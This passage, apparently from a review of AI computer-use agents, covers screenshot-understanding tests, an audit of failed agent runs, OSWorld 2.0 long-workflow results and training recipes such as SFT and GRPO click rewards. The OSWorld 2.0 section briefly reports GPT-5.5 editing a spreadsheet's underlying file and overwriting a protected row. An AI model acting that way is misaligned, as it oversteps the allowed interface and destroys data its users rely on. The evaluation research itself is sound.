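One of their tests has 1,550 pairs of screenshots, each pair taken just before and just after a single action. The model must identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or keyboard command, and then give details such as the position or the keys. It isn't given the task the person was doing.

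Pillai and colleagues score each type of action with a measure called F1. Precision (P) is the share of the model's "drag" answers that really were drags, and recall (R) is the share of real drags that it identified. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

so a model needs both to score well. The last column of the table gives the share of keyboard commands for which the model named exactly the right keys.

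| Model | Click | Text entry | Drag | Scroll | Keyboard command | Exact keys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 33.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 15.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 9.8 |

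The high click scores are misleading because clicks make up 70.8% of the examples. A model that always answered "click" would score 0.83 on clicks, almost as high as GLM-4.6V.

Keyboard commands were the hardest for every model in the table except Claude Opus 4.8, which did worst on scrolls. Many keyboard commands change very little on the screen, which probably makes them hard to recognise. Saving a document, for example, may alter a single character in the title bar. An agent in the middle of a task has an easier job, because it knows which keys it pressed and only has to decide whether they worked. But a model that misses these small changes will sometimes get that wrong too.

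In the other test, the model has to put three screenshots from one recording in order. The screenshots may be minutes apart. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to identify it and put the other two in order. It has to do this without being told in advance whether a set contains a stray screenshot.

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest on sets without a stray screenshot, at 65.1%. Guessing at random among the six possible orders would score 16.7%.

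Claude Opus 4.8 identified 97.1% of the stray screenshots but gave a fully correct answer for only 51.4% of those sets. A fully correct answer also required putting the other two screenshots in order. Random guessing would get that order right half the time, so the model did little better than chance at this step.

GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 often didn't seem to work out an order. Between 38% and 46% of their wrong answers repeated the order in which the prompt presented the screenshots. Telling models what the task was made them better at finding stray screenshots, by 6.9 points on average, but slightly worse at ordering sets that had no stray.

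An agent usually receives its screenshots in the right order, but when a page loads slowly, the newest screenshot can still show the old state. If the model can't tell a "before" screen from an "after" screen, it may repeat an action that has already worked or move on from one that hasn't.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues studied what went wrong in a sample of 150 complete, public runs scored as failures on five benchmarks. Each run included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Four of the benchmarks use web tasks. The fifth, OSWorld, is the original version of the long-workflow benchmark and uses shorter desktop tasks.

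GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged every run separately. Without seeing the models' judgments, two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed.

The reviewers first decided whether the agent had really failed. Sometimes it had completed the task but the benchmark's scoring program had rejected the result, and sometimes the task was impossible.

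| Benchmark | Runs | Real failures | Correct work marked wrong | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The benchmarks gave the wrong result for 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). On WebArena, for instance, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the answer checker rejected the list. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

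With only 150 runs, the 95% interval for the error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the rates for individual benchmarks are much less certain. The four reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs they all examined, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks pass runs that should fail. In *VeriCUA* (2026), an automatic checker disagreed with the recorded labels on 81 of 814 runs from WebArena, OSWorld and the mobile benchmark AndroidWorld. Some of those disagreements may be the checker's mistakes.

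Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that caused each of the 122 real failures. They sorted these mistakes into three tiers: planning, execution, and checking the result.

| Tier | Type of failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (43 runs, 35.2%) | Went against the instructions | 18 |
| | Kept replanning without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
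| Execution (17 runs, 13.9%) | Chose the wrong control or position | 9 |
| | Used a tool incorrectly | 6 |
| | Lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Checking the result (48 runs, 39.3%) | Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 |
| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Failed to check, or checked wrongly | 4 |

Another six failures fitted none of the tiers, and the reviewers could not settle on a tier for the remaining eight.

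Grounding errors were the main cause of only nine of the 122 failures (7.4%). Repeating an action that had no effect was four times as common. This is the strongest evidence so far that poor grounding did not cause most of these agents' failures, but there are a few reasons for caution.

Some of the 36 repeated actions could be grounding errors that nobody recognised. If an agent clicks just beside a button and then repeats the click ten times, the miss came first, so it should count as a grounding failure under the rule about the earliest mistake. But a reviewer may see only that the page didn't change.

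Grounding errors will also be rare if an agent picks elements by identifier, because it can't miss the element it names. The audit pools different agents, so its 7.4% figure may understate grounding errors in agents that rely on screenshots alone.

Agreement between the two model judges was also weaker on causes than on verdicts. Dong and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

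Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judges agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, but most runs were real failures, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, which gives κ = 0.71. For the causes of failure, κ was only 0.41. The judges probably disagreed partly over the distinction between replanning and repetition, because the agent repeats itself in both cases. The cause counts as planning if the agent has no workable alternative, and as checking if it has a good plan but doesn't notice that an action did nothing.

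The choice of rule for identifying the error also matters. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers look for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining steps. Harmless exploration doesn't count as an error. Reviewers sort errors into 16 categories, several of them specific to web pages, such as scrolling back and forth, cycling between pages and leaving a form incomplete. They also record whether the task was already complete before the agent stopped, which distinguishes an agent that couldn't do the task from one that kept going after completing it.

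Repeated actions may be the easiest of these failures to catch. Dong and colleagues suggest that ordinary software, without a model, could scan a run for places where the agent repeats an action and gets the same screen. They haven't tested this, and the software would need to allow for pages that are still loading. An agent warned during a run would still have to choose a better action.

### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

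XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 tasks that use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The results combine web and desktop work.

The benchmark checks an average of 27 conditions at the end of each task. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the share of tasks that pass every check, which it calls binary accuracy. The partial score is the average share of checks passed, with some checks counting more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 20.6% binary accuracy and a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on a set of shorter tasks from the original OSWorld.

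The gap between 20.6% and 54.8% shows that successes cluster strongly. If each of 27 checks passed independently with a probability of 54.8%, an agent would pass all of them about once in eleven million tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on about one task in five. It evidently got nearly everything right on some tasks and much less on others, so multiplying average success rates greatly underestimates how often it passes every check.

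Longer tasks were even harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models in that comparison completed a longer task.

But task length doesn't explain all the failures. Of the tasks that people can finish within half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents (an average partial score below 0.3 across five models), and only 11.1% were easy (an average above 0.7).

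Some of these short tasks depend on timing. On a hotel booking site called TravelHub, a pop-up moves around the screen while the agent is choosing its next action. The agent locates the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. Better grounding would not help. The agent needs to act faster or predict where the pop-up will go.

The agents more often had trouble with information they had to find or keep up to date. All of them were weak when a task required them to infer something unstated, follow many items at once, choose between conflicting sources or respond to changes. The purchase-order task involves several of these demands, and two strong models failed it. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact,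 but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them. They failed most tasks, often after making substantial progress, so they evidently left many mistakes unrepaired rather than having few to repair.

Allowing more steps helped only some models. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13% with 300, but only to 13.9% with 500. Extra steps help an agent that is still making progress, but not one that has mistakenly declared the task finished.

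### Comparing later scores

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after June, but published figures often mix the two measures. In August, Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) announced a 27-billion-parameter computer-use model with a partial score of 65.2%. This is comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not its 20.6% on the other measure. The gain is about ten points, although the two scores come from different organisations.

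The table lists Navigator n2 with some other results available by early December.

| Model | Every check passed (%) | Partial score (%) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Navigator n2 | not given | 65.2 | Yutori |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6 | OpenAI |
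| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Steel |

The best binary accuracy more than doubled in under six months, and the best partial score rose by 23 points. Agents became much better at finishing long workflows, although even the best run left more than half of them incomplete.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Steel, which tracks benchmark results, warns that an August release of OSWorld 2.0 changed the tasks and the grading. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an offline subset of that release, and Anthropic modified tasks and grading for its run of Claude Fable 5.1.

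Even the same model with the same settings can score very differently. Snorkel AI lists another run of Claude Opus 5, also at maximum effort, with 31.4% binary accuracy and a partial score of 68.3%. The two runs may not cover the same tasks. The higher accuracy, 44.33% before rounding, can't be a share of all 108 tasks, since 47 tasks would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%. It does match 43 of 97.

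Navigator n2 also benefited more from a larger step limit than GPT-5.5 did. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives it a partial score of 45.5% with 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500. Over the same range, GPT-5.5 rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Yutori trained Navigator n2 specifically for long tasks, which included teaching it to condense its record of what it has done. This training may be why it kept making progress for longer, but Yutori did not publish a test that isolates the training's effect.

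Part of the progress on OSWorld 2.0 may also come from agents clicking less. Navigator n2 can switch between the screen, the command line and short programs, so it can rename 100 files with one command instead of repeating the same clicks 100 times. In the launch tests, GPT-5.5 already used 78% of its budget on code, files and programming interfaces. Many websites offer no such shortcut, so gains on OSWorld 2.0 may be larger than gains on tasks that an agent has to do through a web page.

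## How are models trained to act on interfaces, and what do they gain?

Most recent training methods start from a general model. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of correct actions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then let it try actions and reward the ones that work (reinforcement learning, or RL). The gains can be large, but they depend heavily on the data and on how good the general model already was.

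### Where the training data comes from

Rendered web pages provide grounding data without anyone labelling elements by hand. To draw a page, a browser computes the box that each element occupies, so software can take a screenshot, read off the boxes and pair each one with an instruction such as "click the search button". In *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write HTML that imitates crowded professional programs, such as the code editor VS Code, then rendered the pages at high resolution and extracted the icons and input fields.

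Grounding data often contains mistakes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, found problems with about 23% of the instructions in open grounding datasets. To catch wrong boxes, Zhao and colleagues used OmniParser V2 to detect the controls in the screenshots, then dropped examples whose labelled box overlapped too little with the detected controls. They also dropped easy examples, such as nearly empty pages with very large buttons.

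The wording of the instructions matters too. Zhou and colleagues had models describe each target by its appearance, function, location and purpose. For the button on the truck rental site, the descriptions might be "the green button", "the button that starts the search", "the button below the dates" and "find me a truck".

A model trained on pairs like these learns where things are, but not which one to use next. To teach that, developers use trajectories, which are records of whole tasks with a screenshot and an action for each step. Researchers used recorded demonstrations to train the web agents WebGUM in 2023 and ScribeAgent in 2024. *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides 31,725 trajectories from 428 real websites, more than 13 times as many trajectories as the earlier Mind2Web.

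To build WebChain, Fan and colleagues first used software to list each site's functions, such as filters and sorting options. A language model then wrote tasks that used only those functions, and people carried them out, taking about ten steps per task. The researchers used people because logins, CAPTCHAs and other bot checks often stop automatic collection.

Models can generate trajectories where such checks don't interfere. In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o attempt tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and GPT-4.1 retry the ones GPT-4o failed. Together the two models completed 26% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 also judged which runs had succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 86% of a sample of 100.

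Researchers can also get more out of existing data. To train the GUI-Libra models, Yang and colleagues started with about 170,000 steps from public web and mobile datasets and had a stronger model write out the reasoning behind each one. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B to predict each action ten times and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recorded action. They also had a larger model draw a box around the described target and kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside it. About 81,000 steps remained. This filtering removes bad labels but probably also some steps that are just difficult. Only 14.3% of the remaining data came from the web.

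### Learning from correct examples

In SFT, the model receives an input x (the task, its history and a screenshot) and learns to produce a recorded answer y. The loss is

L = −log π(y | x)

averaged over the training examples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. This equals the sum of the cross-entropy losses of the individual tokens. (The self-distillation that taught Qwen2.5-VL-32B to check its cursor was a variant of this.)

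A problem arises when the answer includes written reasoning. The reasoning in GUI-Libra's data averages 210 tokens per step, while a pair of coordinates takes only a few, so most of the loss comes from the reasoning. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the tokens different weights:

L = −[log π(c) + α_a log π(a) + α_g log π(g)] / (|c| + α_a|a| + α_g|g|)

Here c is the reasoning, a is the action without its coordinates, g is the coordinates, and |c|, |a| and |g| are their lengths in tokens. Each probability is conditional on the input and the earlier part of the answer. Yang and colleagues set α_a to 2 and α_g to 4.

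Suppose an answer has 210 reasoning tokens, 40 action tokens and 10 coordinate tokens. Counting each action token twice and each coordinate token four times raises the coordinates' share of the total weight from about 4% (10/260) to about 12% (40/330). Yang and colleagues also trained on a second copy of each example without the reasoning, in which the coordinates' share is a third (40/120).

They tested the effect on grounding with ScreenSpot-V2. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

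| Training | Answering directly (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers with reasoning | not reported | 79.0 |
| SFT on answers with and without reasoning | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| The same, with weighted tokens | 86.8 | 83.4 |
| The same, followed by RL | 88.5 | 89.3 |

*GUI-Actor* reports a score of 88.8% for the original model. The test set-ups may differ, but it seems that SFT with long reasoning made this model worse at grounding and that the rest of the recipe mostly reversed the loss.

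Other results also suggest that reasoning can hurt grounding. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 46.6% for the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.6% for the ordinary version. On PointerBench, however, more reasoning usually helped the leading general models of 2026. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to interfere with grounding, and the last row of the table suggests that RL can remove the conflict.

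### Rewarding clicks

RL can reward every point on a button equally, whereas SFT on written coordinates usually accepts only one. If the target's box runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), the usual reward for a click at (x, y) is

R = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and R = 0 otherwise

Many recipes use this reward with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training compares the answers with each other. Each answer i gets an advantage

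A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. To keep the steps small, it maximises the average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

where ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the model gains nothing from raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% before it samples again.

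Suppose the "Find Your Truck" button runs from (600, 400) to (720, 440), and the model samples four clicks. The table compares the usual reward with a simple distance-based one I chose, which is 1 at the button's centre and falls steadily to 0 at 200 pixels away.

| Click | Distance from centre | Hit-or-miss reward | Advantage | Distance-based reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (660, 420), the exact centre | 0 | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.12 |
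| (605, 436), near a corner | 57 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.71 | +0.34 |
| (730, 420), just off the button | 70 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.65 | +0.16 |
| (300, 150), far away | 450 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.62 |

With this distance-based reward, the click just off the button gets a positive advantage, so training makes that miss more likely. The reward is also higher for the click at the centre than for the one at the corner, although both would press the button.

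A distance-based reward helps when every click in a group misses. Under the hit-or-miss rule, all the rewards and advantages are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. A distance-based reward still gives closer misses a higher score, which should matter most for a model that rarely hits the target. MAI-UI's models had already been through SFT, and Zhou and colleagues kept the simple reward after finding that denser ones performed about as well.

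Groups in which every click hits are just as uninformative. If a model hits a target 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight clicks will be all hits (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At a hit rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups will be all hits or all misses. Zhao and colleagues therefore had their model try each example eight times before RL and kept those with a success rate between 0% and 75%.

They also made two changes that had little to do with rewards: they trained the vision encoder, which they had previously kept frozen, and they adjusted image sizes. Until then, they had limited training screenshots to 2000 × 2000 pixels but tested the model on larger ones. Raising the training limit and shrinking the largest test images together added more than 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. Extra detail evidently helps less if a model has never trained on images that large.

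### Rewarding steps and whole tasks

The same method can reward a step in a recorded task. The model receives the overall goal and has to choose both the action and the position. Fan and colleagues add a score for the type of action to a score for its details, so a click that misses the box still gets partial reward for the correct action type. Yang and colleagues multiply the scores for action type, text and position, so one error reduces the product to zero, and a click that misses gets only a small reward for having a valid format.

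Both schemes share the weakness of offline evaluation, which gives no credit for valid actions that differ from the recording. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability: a match is reliably right, but a mismatch may be right or wrong. They derive a lower limit on the chance J that an agent completes a task:

J ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is how often the model chooses the recorded action, and η is how often it chooses a different action that is also valid. C measures how much the pages the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings, and it is 1 if each page is equally common in both. The formula assumes that every failed task contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a kind of page missing from the recordings.

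On ten-step tasks with C = 1 and M = 0.90, a model that makes a different but valid choice at 8% of steps (η = 0.08) completes at least 80% of tasks. If its different choices are never valid, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Two models with the same offline score can therefore complete very different shares of tasks.

During RL, C and η can both change without a visible effect on the reward. To limit this, Yang and colleagues add a KL divergence penalty for drifting from the model that RL started with. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance on mobile tasks got worse, both offline (on recordings) and interactively (in working apps). Across saved versions of the model, the correlation between offline and interactive scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

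The alternative is to reward only the finished task. Zhou and colleagues trained MAI-UI this way on more than 35 Android apps, so none of the training used ordinary websites. A run earned a reward if it completed the task and a penalty if it kept repeating an action or a short cycle of actions. A program checked the result where possible, and a model judged the rest. The checks agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, so some rewards were wrong.

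This approach doesn't penalise alternative routes, but it needs a lot of hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 512 copies of the phone software at once and reset each copy after every attempt. Going from 32 copies to 512 raised the success rate by 5.2 points, and allowing 50 steps per attempt instead of 15 raised it by 4.3 points. A live shop or bank website can't be reset like this, which is a good reason to train models on self-hosted copies.

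### Combining grounding and planning

WebChain and GUI-Libra both combine the two kinds of data, but with different results.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with RL on recorded steps. They tested whether it helped to train the model first with SFT on 5,000 examples with written reasoning, or with a separate round of RL on grounding alone. The test set was 1,200 steps held out from WebChain.

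| Training before the main RL stage | Step success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3 |
| Reasoning examples | 62.9 |
| Grounding | 63.2 |
| Both | 65.8 |

The separate gains of 2.6 and 2.9 points add up almost exactly to the combined gain of 5.5, as one would expect if the two kinds of training fix different errors. With 1,200 steps, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the separate gains are uncertain and the combined gain is more convincing. Fan and colleagues describe this as a test of long-horizon planning, but the model only has to choose the next action at each step.

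Prompting the model to reason during the grounding stage made it better at grounding but a worse starting point for learning to plan, since its planning was weaker after the main RL stage.

Yang and colleagues found a more direct conflict between grounding and task performance. Their RL data consisted of 40,000 steps from whole tasks. When they mixed in 20,000 examples in which the model only had to locate a described element, grounding improved but performance on Mind2Web fell.

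| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Mind2Web steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.8 | 41.2 |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 54.3 | 49.1 |
| GUI-Libra-4B with grounding data | 61.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7 | 43.8 |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 54.1 | 50.3 |
| GUI-Libra-8B with grounding data | 59.9 | 49.5 |

The smaller model lost 5.2 points on Mind2Web, most of what it had gained, while the larger one lost 0.8. On harder mobile tasks, the smaller model gained 1.5 points and the larger one lost 3.9. Scores fell on average, but the change is hard to predict for any one model and test.

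The order of training may explain why grounding data helped in one study and often hurt in the other. Fan and colleagues taught grounding before planning, whereas Yang and colleagues mixed the two in a single stage. The studies also started from different models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is much weaker at grounding than either Qwen3-VL model, so it had more to gain. Neither study separates the effect of training order from that of the starting model. MAI-UI's developers also mostly trained grounding and tasks separately, using SFT for grounding and then tasks, followed by RL in the same order.

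Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B after each stage of their training recipe on Mind2Web, which uses recorded web pages, and AndroidWorld, which uses whole tasks in working mobile apps.

| Training | Mind2Web steps (%) | AndroidWorld tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| SFT with mixed examples and weighted tokens | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| The same, followed by RL | 42.7 | 25.2 |
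| The same, with reasoning removed throughout | 43.4 | 12.2 |

RL produced the largest gains on both tests. Written reasoning made almost no difference on recorded pages but doubled the success rate in working apps. Reasoning may look unnecessary on recordings because they always show the page that a correct earlier step led to, so the model never has to work out what went wrong.

The full recipe also helped on working websites. WebArena-Lite-v2 uses self-hosted sites and Online-Mind2Web uses live ones.

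| Original model | WebArena-Lite-v2, before (%) | After (%) | Online-Mind2Web, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.8 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.9 | 22.6 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 28.0 |

The Online-Mind2Web figures are averages of scores from two model judges, and those scores differed widely. For the trained 8B model, one judge passed 19.3% of the tasks and the other 36.7%. With either judge, the trained model scored eight or nine points higher than the original model, so the gain is more trustworthy than the success rate.

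GUI-Libra-8B was about as good as Qwen3-VL-8B at finding controls, scoring 1.4 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro and 1.4 points lower on ScreenSpot-V2. Its improvement on websites must therefore have come mostly from choosing better actions. It still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks on both web benchmarks.

### Before and after on ScreenSpot-Pro

Training aimed at grounding has produced much larger gains on ScreenSpot-Pro's desktop screenshots. The table compares each trained model with the general model it started from, with both scores taken from the same paper.

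| Trained model | Original model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6 | 44.6 | 17.0 |
| MAI-UI-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 41.9 | 57.4 | 15.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.9 | 65.8 | 15.9 |
| GUI-Libra-8B with grounding data | Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7 | 59.9 | 7.2 |

*GUI-Actor* achieved its gain with supervised fine-tuning alone, on about a million screenshots, although it also changed how the model outputs a position. MAI-UI used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its scores here exclude the optional zoom step, which raises the 8B model's score to 70.9%.

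The size of a gain depends partly on who tested the original model. Zhou and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 49.9%, Yang and colleagues measured it at 52.7%, and *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* lists it at 54.6%. MAI-UI-8B's gain is 15.9 points over the lowest of these scores and 11.2 points over the highest.

A few baseline scores look wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-2B followed 88.1% of simple instructions but 0.0% of those phrased as goals on the web pages of MMBench-GUI L2, another grounding benchmark. A model that finds most buttons by description should find at least a few by purpose, so the zero probably reflects a problem with the answer format. If so, comparing it with MAI-UI-2B's 76.0% on the same goal-phrased instructions overstates what MAI-UI-2B learned about interfaces.

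The 8B results on those web pages are more believable. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 96.8% of the simple instructions before training and 95.8% after. On instructions phrased as goals, it improved from 72.1% to 86.0%. This recent general model could nearly always find a plainly described element on a web page before any specialised training. The gains came from working out which element a goal calls for.

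General models also improved a great deal between generations. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 27.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B about 50% to 55%. The original Qwen3-VL-8B beats GUI-Actor-7B, a specialised model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so moving to the next general model raised the score more than GUI-Actor's training did.

The general models may owe part of their improvement to interface training, so this doesn't mean that such training is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues describe Qwen3-VL's grounding as already well optimised, so they started from POINTS-1.5, a model with very little grounding ability. With open datasets, rendered pages and RL, their 8B model reached 59.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, higher than any of the scores for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. A model therefore doesn't need to start with strong grounding to acquire it.

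### When the test resembles the training data

The largest gain comes from GUI-360°, whose training and test tasks come from the same collection. Mu and colleagues used 80% of their successful Office trajectories for training and 20% for testing. All the tasks start from only 66 template documents, and the same automatic agent carried them out. The training data therefore includes the same programs, very similar documents and the same style of instruction as the test.

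| Model | Grounding before SFT (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.8 | 82.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.3 | 82.5 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a specialised model, led the other model by more than 26 points at the start, but by only 0.2 points after both had trained on the same Office data. The choice of starting model made little difference on familiar screens.

Choosing the whole next action from a screenshot was harder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 17.5% to 50.1% with training. In Word, most of the improvement was in the details of the action, such as the click position or the text to enter, which it got right 15.8% of the time before training and 49.4% after. It picked the right kind of action 63.0% of the time before training and 81.2% after.

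When the models also received a list of controls from the accessibility data, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 25.8%. GPT-4.1, with no training on this collection, rose from 2.8% with screenshots alone to 39.2% with the list. The fine-tuned model was far better than GPT-4.1 with screenshots alone, but it used the list poorly, even though the list largely solved the grounding problem for GPT-4.1.

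## Where does the gain from fine-tuning carry over, and where does it not?

Fine-tuned models do best on websites, tasks and instructions that resemble their training data. Their advantage usually shrinks as the resemblance decreases, and in one case it disappeared when only the prompt and answer format changed.

### Mind2Web on recordings and on live sites

Mind2Web has three test splits, each less like its training data than the last, so they give an early measure of how well training carries over. In early 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4V with two smaller models fine-tuned on 1,009 Mind2Web tasks from 73 websites. FLAN-T5-XL takes page code as input, and BLIP-2-T5-XL also takes a screenshot. GPT-4V was not fine-tuned on these tasks and chose each target from a list of text options.

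| Model | New tasks (% of steps) | New websites (% of steps) | New domains (% of steps) | Live tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL (fine-tuned) | 53.5 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 8.9 |
| BLIP-2-T5-XL (fine-tuned) | 47.0 | 37.0 | 38.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4V (prompted) | 40.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

FLAN-T5-XL's step success was 12.4 points lower on new websites than on new tasks, and 14.6 points lower on new domains. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with its training, because GPT-4V also did worse, by 7.8 and 3.4 points. FLAN-T5-XL's lead over GPT-4V is therefore a better measure of what carried over. The lead was 13.3 points on new tasks, 8.7 on new websites and 2.1 on new domains, so about two-thirds of it remained on new websites in familiar domains, but very little in new domains.

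On live websites, GPT-4V completed 34 of 90 tasks and FLAN-T5-XL completed eight. On recordings of the same tasks, FLAN-T5-XL did better, making at most one wrong step in 24.4% of them, compared with 12.2% for GPT-4V. FLAN-T5-XL had trained on the crowd workers' routes, which probably gave it an advantage on the recordings, where only the recorded route counts as correct.

The comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size, because GPT-4V is a much larger model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was still competitive for an agent that works on one known website, and that prompting a large model was better for one that has to work on many.

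### RiskWebWorld

Two years later, the gap between general and specialised models was much larger on *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark of 1,513 commercial web tasks. The tasks come from a production system that checks online merchants, products and shipments for signs of risk. In one task, the agent receives a ship's name with a voyage number mixed into it. It has to remove the number, search for the ship on a tracking site and report its last port and its destination.

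The websites often show CAPTCHAs and cookie notices, load slowly or redirect the agent. For 443 of the tasks, the agent gets a written procedure, and the same 443 tasks appear a second time without it. The other 627 have no procedure. An agent can take up to 20 steps, and a run ends early after three failed actions in a row.

| Model | Type | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 49.1 |
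| GPT-5.2 | General | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General | 42.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | General | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | General | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | General | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | General | 2.2 |
| BU-30B | Specialised | 32.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 1.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B | Specialised | 0.0 |
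| GUI-G1-3B | Specialised | 0.0 |
| ShowUI-2B | Specialised | 0.0 |

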